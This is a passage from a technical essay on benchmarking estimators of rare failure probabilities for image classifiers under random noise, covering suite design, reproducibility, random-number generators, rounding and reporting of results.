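1. A single sample starts at a random draw and climbs through rising levels, as in splitting, until it fails or gets stuck.
2. The program stores the end point. Later samples have to stay off any hill that it has already explored. Two points $x$ and $y$ count as being on the same hill if $s\big(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\big)\ge\min(s(x),s(y))$, meaning that the score does not dip below both of them halfway between.
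3. If new starting points keep landing on known hills, the program adds more and more noise to them, so that the search begins further out.
4. Once the search ends, the failures it found become starting points for exploring each region. The program fits a mixture of distributions to the results and uses it as the proposal for importance sampling.

The method needs only scores, not gradients, but none of the five problems involves a trained neural network. With its default settings, it searches for about ten starting points, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that it will almost certainly underestimate $p$ if the number of important regions is larger than that. Nobody knows how many such regions a typical image classifier has around an image. A suite should therefore include problems with one region, two unequal regions and many regions, as well as a misleading slope like Breitung's.

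### Who chooses the problems

Four of the five problems in this comparison have features that often make methods such as SIS and iCE fail. That choice is reasonable in a paper that introduces a remedy, but a benchmark that used only these problems would be unfair. If each team entering a method could propose the same number of problems, and every method had to run on all of them, no single team's choices would decide the result. The organisers could also publish each method's score excluding the problems its own team proposed.

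*RobustBench* (2021), a benchmark that ranks image classifiers by adversarial robustness, restricts which networks may enter. The restrictions are meant to keep out networks that make gradient-based attacks ineffective without becoming more robust, since these would distort the ranking. A suite for comparing estimators should include a few such networks, because they show which methods depend on informative gradients.

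RobustBench scores every network with AutoAttack, and developers could adapt their networks to that one test. It therefore welcomes outside evaluations with attacks designed for a particular network, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. The organisers of an estimator suite could accept similar challenges to their reference values. Suppose the reference value of $p$ is $10^{-8}$, and someone finds 50 failures in 100 million independent draws. This result shows with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least $3.9\times10^{-7}$, and anyone can repeat the test.

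### Hidden problems and limits on tuning

If every problem and its answer are public, a team can adjust a method's settings until its estimates match the answers. Even teams that don't intend to do this tend to keep the settings that work on the problems they can see. Kinnear and DiazDelaO used the same settings for NIS on all five problems, but tried several numbers of mixture components for iCE and reported the best for each problem. This favours iCE, so it strengthens their case for NIS, but it also makes the figures for iCE better than a user could expect on a new problem without a known answer.

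Hidden problems reduce this risk, and for artificial problems they require almost no extra work. The organisers could give each submission new problems with exact answers by changing the distances to the boundary in a formula and rotating the inputs at random. Rotation leaves $p$ unchanged if the noise is independent Gaussian with equal variance in every input, because such noise has the same distribution in every direction. Rotation also removes any advantage a method gets from moving one input at a time along the original axes.

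Trained networks are harder to use as hidden problems because each new problem needs its own long reference run, so the organisers would have to reuse them. Each score they return reveals a little about the answers. They could limit the number of submissions, report only coarse scores until a deadline, and then publish and replace the problems. A separate public set would still let developers find bugs and choose settings.

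### Penalties for wrong answers

The verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool that is right with probability $q$ earns $10q-150(1-q)$ points on average by answering. This is positive only when $q$ is above 93.75%, and a tool with a lower chance of being right does better by giving no verdict.

Breitung's two slopes are an example of how this would apply to estimators. If the limit on the failure probability is $10^{-5}$, the correct verdict is that the network fails. A run that finds only the smaller region returns about $2.9\times10^{-7}$ and wrongly passes the network. A method that makes this mistake in one run out of ten and is right in the rest averages $0.9\times10-0.1\times150=-6$ points, less than a method that never answers.

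In a benchmark for safety decisions, a heavy penalty for passing a dangerous network makes sense because that is the worst outcome. Wrongly failing a safe network is less serious and could have a smaller penalty. But the size of each penalty is a judgement about consequences, and the right values for a car and a photo library are different. Publishing how often each method makes each mistake would let readers apply their own penalties.

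### How many problems are enough

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five failure probabilities, three input sizes, three architectures, two kinds of training and four shapes of failure region make 360 combinations. With 30 runs per combination and a million calls per run, one estimator would need about 11 billion calls. This would take 90 days at five million calls an hour, the speed that Webb and colleagues reached on their largest network.

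Changing one factor at a time from a standard case would need only 13 problems, but it would miss failures that arise from combinations of factors. For example, iCE was accurate on the "meatball" with two inputs and on portfolio losses with 252 inputs, but it failed on the "meatball" with 100 inputs, so neither the shape nor the number of inputs alone was enough to make it fail. A reasonable compromise is to test each shape with each number of inputs and vary the other factors one at a time. That makes 19 problems, or just under five days of computation per estimator on the same assumptions.

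### One ranking or several

A single ranking is easy to use, requires a method to handle the whole suite, and stops each team from claiming first place in a category of its choosing. But the mix of problems can decide the winner, as two of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's problems show. The table below estimates the number of calls needed for a 10% relative error, using their published spreads and average numbers of calls and assuming that a user averages repeated runs.

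| Method | Breitung's two slopes, 100 inputs | Portfolio losses, 102 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 3.1 million | 55,000 |
| SIS | 6.7 million | 39,000 |
| iCE | never, as its average is 99% too low | 3,000 |
| NIS | 9,400 | 21,000 |

These figures are rough, particularly for SIS on the first problem, because 100 runs measure such a large spread poorly, but the differences are still big enough to matter. NIS is the only specialised method that beats crude Monte Carlo on the two slopes. On portfolio losses, however, it needs about seven times as many calls as iCE, because there is only one important region and NIS wastes calls searching for others. iCE would therefore rank first in a suite made mostly of problems like the portfolio, but including a few misleading slopes would put NIS ahead.

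Results by type of problem are therefore more useful to an engineer who knows something about the network, such as whether gradients are available or roughly how rare failures are. But the engineer usually doesn't know the shape of the failure region, and so can't tell which shape's results apply. In that case, a method's worst result across the shapes is a better guide than its average, because it shows how badly the method could do on a difficult network.

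A benchmark can also publish an overall score if it fixes the problem types and their weights before anyone submits a method. A suitable score would be the share of runs whose estimates fall within a factor of two of $p$ on a fixed budget, averaged first within each type and then across types. Unlike PRBench's composite, this score does not change when another method is added or removed. Adding more easy problems of one type would not change that type's weight.

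## What makes a result reproducible

A benchmark score is only useful if other people can obtain it again. For an estimator with random output, there are three ways to check this:

- A rerun uses the original code and settings.
- A re-implementation uses new code that someone has written from the paper.
- A replication tests whether the conclusion holds with new draws, other pictures or newly trained networks.

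### What each check reveals

Rerunning a method with the same seed, the number that starts the random generator, should give exactly the same estimate. If it does, the published code and settings are probably complete, but the estimate may still be wrong. A program that always returns half the true failure probability $p$ would pass this test. Rerunning with different seeds shows how much the estimate varies. On MNIST, Tit and colleagues ran Last Particle ten times on the same picture and got the same decision every time, even though two-particle estimates are very noisy.

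A re-implementation can expose coding errors and gaps in the paper, but its result will rarely match the original exactly. If two correct programs each have a relative error of 10%, their estimates can differ by 28%. Averages over 30 runs of each program should agree to within about 5%, so a larger gap would suggest that the programs do different things.

A replication's result also varies with the choice of pictures and networks. Tit and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet pictures per network with noise of radius 0.02, and certified 81% for ResNet-50 and 71% for MobileNet. If the two sets of pictures were independent, the standard error of this ten-point difference would be about six points, so another 100 pictures per network could reverse the order. Using the same pictures for both networks would probably make the comparison more precise.

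Robustness to random noise is easier to check than robustness to attacks, because a better attack can later lower an adversarial robustness score. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that, among hundreds of papers on adversarial defences, they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

### Two sets of results for one method

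*PRBench* shows how a small discrepancy can reveal a hidden difference. Zhang and colleagues report results for TRADES training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, in the main comparison and in a later case study:

| | Main comparison | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.34% | 83.34% |
| Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack | 54.09% | 53.6% |
| PR at 0.08 | 97.74% | 97.61% |
| PR at 0.12 | 94.55% | 94.56% |

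The identical clean accuracy suggests that both columns describe the same network. If so, the random draws cannot explain the gap of 0.13 points at radius 0.08, because with 100 draws on each of 8,334 pictures, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.023 points. Either two separately trained networks happened to classify the same number of clean pictures correctly, or something in the evaluation changed. An identifier for each checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained network) would show which.

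Wang and colleagues' slides for non-parametric PR contain a similar discrepancy, listing 74.53% for VGG-16 in one table and 74.47% in another with the same settings. New random draws could explain the difference, because two runs could differ by about 0.13 points by chance if each used 100 draws per picture.

### The random generator

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula. A classic one is

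$$X_{n+1} = (aX_n + c) \bmod m,$$

where the seed is $X_0$. The sequence must repeat after at most $m$ numbers. With $m = 2^{32}$ it would repeat after about 5.5 million noisy MNIST pictures, far too soon for a reference run of ten billion draws. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that the default generator in the Python library NumPy, PCG64, has a much larger 128-bit state, while PyTorch uses a different generator called Philox. The same seed therefore gives different noise in the two libraries.

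The order of the draws matters too. If a program skips misclassified pictures, two networks with different mistakes will receive different noise on most of the remaining pictures. Changing the batch size can have the same effect. Deriving a separate seed for each picture from its index in the dataset avoids both problems.

Dahiya and colleagues also tested a faulty random number generator. They tampered with PCG64 and used it for randomised smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 10,000 draws per picture to compute each certified radius. Their most effective change made all the noise positive by altering only the sign bit, at most one bit in every 64. Among pictures that kept the same predicted class, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% and grew 81-fold in one case. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the tampering at their default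 settings.

This evidence is by analogy, because the tampering was deliberate and the factor of 81 applies to a radius, not to $p$. But smoothing and PR estimation both start by counting a network's answers on noisy pictures, so a faulty generator could distort either. Checking the noise itself is more useful here than checking the bits. The all-positive noise has a mean of about 0.2 instead of 0, a difference of 44 standard errors in a single CIFAR-10 picture.

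Choosing the wrong distribution can also have surprising effects. In another experiment, Dahiya and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.25) with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25. The uniform noise is weaker, but the smoothed classifier got only 128 of the 374 pictures right that it had classified correctly with Gaussian noise. The underlying network had been trained on the Gaussian noise, which may explain the large drop.

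### From noise to network input

Many programs normalise images by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, adding noise of radius 8/255 after normalisation is equivalent to adding noise of radius 2/255 before it. For the linear classifier used earlier, adding the noise after normalisation instead of before would reduce $p$ from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to practically zero. A paper therefore has to state whether noise is added before or after normalisation. It also has to describe any clipping, which can have a large effect on $p$ too.

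Saving a noisy picture usually rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. For the linear classifier at radius 8/255, rounding to the nearest level raises $p$ by only about 10%. Some conversions to whole numbers always round down, which darkens every pixel by half a level on average. If the classifier has 784 equal negative weights, these shifts add up and raise $p$ to about 2.4%. With weights of mixed sign, most of the effect would cancel. Dahiya and colleagues mention such rounding as a possible problem for smoothing. In their example, noise changes a pixel from 245 to 235.3, which the program stores as 236 instead of the nearest level, 235.

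JPEG compression had a much larger effect in one documented case. ImageNet-C is a collection of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Its makers released the corrupted pictures as JPEG files, along with code for creating the corruptions in memory. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network on both. With the strongest Gaussian noise, a version trained on noisy pictures was 57% accurate on the pictures corrupted in memory but only 10% accurate on the JPEG files. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five strengths of Gaussian noise.

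| Training | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise seems to give a 27-point advantage on pictures kept in memory, but less than four points on the compressed files. This bears directly on PR, because accuracy on randomly disturbed pictures is the average PR over all pictures, with the true class as the reference. Neither column is necessarily wrong. The JPEG result may be more relevant for a camera that compresses its pictures before passing them to the network, but a benchmark of pure Gaussian noise should store its pictures without loss.

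Ford and colleagues could not create motion blur, snow or frost in memory because they were unable to install some of the software the code requires.

### Rounding errors and hardware

The precision of random numbers matters most when a rare failure depends on only a few inputs. A program that makes Gaussian noise by applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a uniform number with 24 random bits can produce values only up to about 5.3 standard deviations. If a network fails only when one input exceeds six standard deviations, $p$ is about $10^{-9}$, but this program would never find a failure, however long it ran. With 53 bits, the limit rises to about 8.2 standard deviations. A related fault in data privacy provides further evidence by analogy. Dahiya and colleagues cite a 2012 discovery that textbook methods for generating Laplace noise in floating-point arithmetic gave an inaccurate distribution, which broke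 privacy guarantees.

The choice of score can also make splitting methods give wrong estimates. Tit and colleagues define the score using either class probabilities or logits, the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities. Both give the same $p$ in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 when its logit is more than about 17 above all the others. Many samples can then tie at a score of −1. If moves rarely leave this region, Last Particle keeps deleting particles without raising the level. Each deletion still lowers the estimate, so the program could certify a network that often fails.

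Graphics processors (GPUs) can also give slightly different results on each run, because the order of additions can vary and affects rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. For crude Monte Carlo the effect is usually negligible. If rounding shifts the margin score by a hundred-thousandth of its standard deviation, a linear classifier's $p$ of $10^{-6}$ changes by about 0.005%. But in an adaptive method, a tiny difference can turn a rejected move into an accepted one and change every later sample. The estimates should still have the same distribution, so comparing many runs from each machine makes more sense than expecting identical digits.

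### Stored perturbations or a sampler

A benchmark can publish the perturbations themselves or the program that generates them. Stored perturbations remove any doubt about the noise, and they make comparisons of networks more precise. Suppose network A fails on 2% of draws and network B on 1.5%, and B fails only on draws where A also fails. With separate draws for each network, the variance of the estimated difference is

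$$\frac{0.02\times0.98+0.015\times0.985}{n}\approx\frac{0.0344}{n}.$$

With shared draws, the networks disagree on only 0.5% of draws, so the variance of the estimated difference is $0.005\times0.995/n\approx0.0050/n$. Sharing therefore gives the same precision with about a seventh of the draws. The advantage shrinks if the networks fail on different draws.

If everyone uses the same stored noise draws, they also share the same sampling error, and rerunning the test on those draws cannot reduce it. Developers could also tune their networks to the stored noise. When failures are rare, the files also become too large. PRBench's 100 draws for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about 12 gigabytes in 32-bit format, which is manageable. But measuring a failure probability of $p = 10^{-6}$ to within 10% needs a hundred million draws, which would take 1.2 terabytes for a single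 picture. A seed takes a few bytes.

Stored draws are also of little use to adaptive estimators. Splitting could start from them, but it must generate new samples at every level. Importance sampling also needs the density of the noise, and Last Particle needs the conversion from Gaussian values.

Some kinds of noise have no ordinary density. For example, when Gaussian noise is clipped at one standard deviation, each pixel lands exactly on a limit 32% of the time. The noise that Wang and colleagues learn also has no ordinary density, because it is enlarged from far fewer dimensions than an image has. In both cases, the estimator can work with the original Gaussian or mixture values, whose density is known, and treat clipping or enlargement as the first step of the network.

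A benchmark of estimators therefore needs both the sampler and this density. A few hundred stored draws would still help check that a new implementation of the sampler produces the same noise.

### What the released code specifies

In the appendix to *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues describe their training settings in detail, including learning rates, attack step sizes and the four H100 GPUs, but they give less detail about how they measured PR. Their introduction links to a code repository for "all experimental details", yet in the appendix they still promise a public repository after peer review. The text of the December 2025 leaderboard page mentions neither checkpoints nor stored perturbations.

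Wang and colleagues also link to a public repository for non-parametric PR. Their slides list the radius, the number of mixture components and the GPU, but not the seed or the number of draws per image. Reproducing the exact result also requires the trained mixture, because retraining could produce different noise.

Karimtito's GitHub repository *efficient-statistical* contains the code for Tit and colleagues' paper, with one script per experiment. The instructions list the operating system and Python version, and a separate file lists the required packages. Users can set the number of particles, the critical probability, the number of moves, the error rate and the number of runs, but the instructions list no option for the seed.

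The code is especially valuable because the paper contains misprints. The mistaken $\Phi^{-1}$ in its formula for uniform noise, mentioned earlier, would quickly become obvious because it is undefined for about 66% of Gaussian values. A misprint in the formula for the false-certification rate, $t^m$ instead of $t^{m-1}$, is harder to notice. It would make the program stop one deletion too early, for example after 63 deletions instead of 64 with two particles and a critical probability of $10^{-10}$.

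Webb and colleagues' code is also available in *statistical-robustness*, a copy hosted by karimtito. It includes a trained DenseNet, and the name of another checkpoint records the batch size, learning rate, optimiser and seed. But according to the instructions, the code needs the "latest versions" of NumPy and PyTorch, which change over time. The experiment code also "was not completely rerun" because of the computation required, and the code for one experiment is available only on request.

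### A reporting record

The following record describes Tit and colleagues' result that Last Particle certified 71% of ImageNet pictures for MobileNet at radius 0.02. The entries come from the main paper, and an appendix has further implementation details. "Blank" marks information the main paper does not give for this result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is $p$ below $10^{-15}$ at each picture? |
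| Permitted error rate $\alpha$ | **Blank** |
| Definition of failure | The answer differs from the answer on the undisturbed picture |
| Network | MobileNet |
| Checkpoint | **Blank** |
| Pictures | 100 test pictures that the network classifies correctly |
| List of the pictures | **Blank** |
| Noise | Uniform in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.02 |
| Pixel scale and normalisation | **Blank** |
| Clipping and rounding of pixels | **Blank** |
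| Estimator settings | 2 particles, 20 moves per replacement, automatic strength of moves |
| Score | Margin between classes; **blank** on whether it uses probabilities or logits |
| Random generator and seed | **Blank** |
| Number of runs per picture | **Blank** |
| Arithmetic precision | **Blank** |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 GPU |
| Average cost per picture | 1,388 model calls, 20.8 seconds |
| Version of the code | **Blank** |

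The missing details on pixel scale and normalisation could matter most, because without them readers can't be sure how strong the noise was. The missing seed matters less, since a new seed should give a similar percentage if the method is stable.

The published call counts narrow down the missing $\alpha$. At a critical probability of $10^{-15}$, certifying a picture with two particles takes 97 deletions if $\alpha$ is 0.1%, 90 if it is 1%, and 81 if it is 10%. For ResNet-50 at the same radius, Last Particle certified 81% of pictures and averaged 1,537 calls. If $\alpha$ were 0.1%, the certified pictures alone would bring that average to 1,571, at 97 deletions each and 20 calls per deletion. So if both networks had the same settings, $\alpha$ was not 0.1%, but the counts are consistent with either 1% or 10%.
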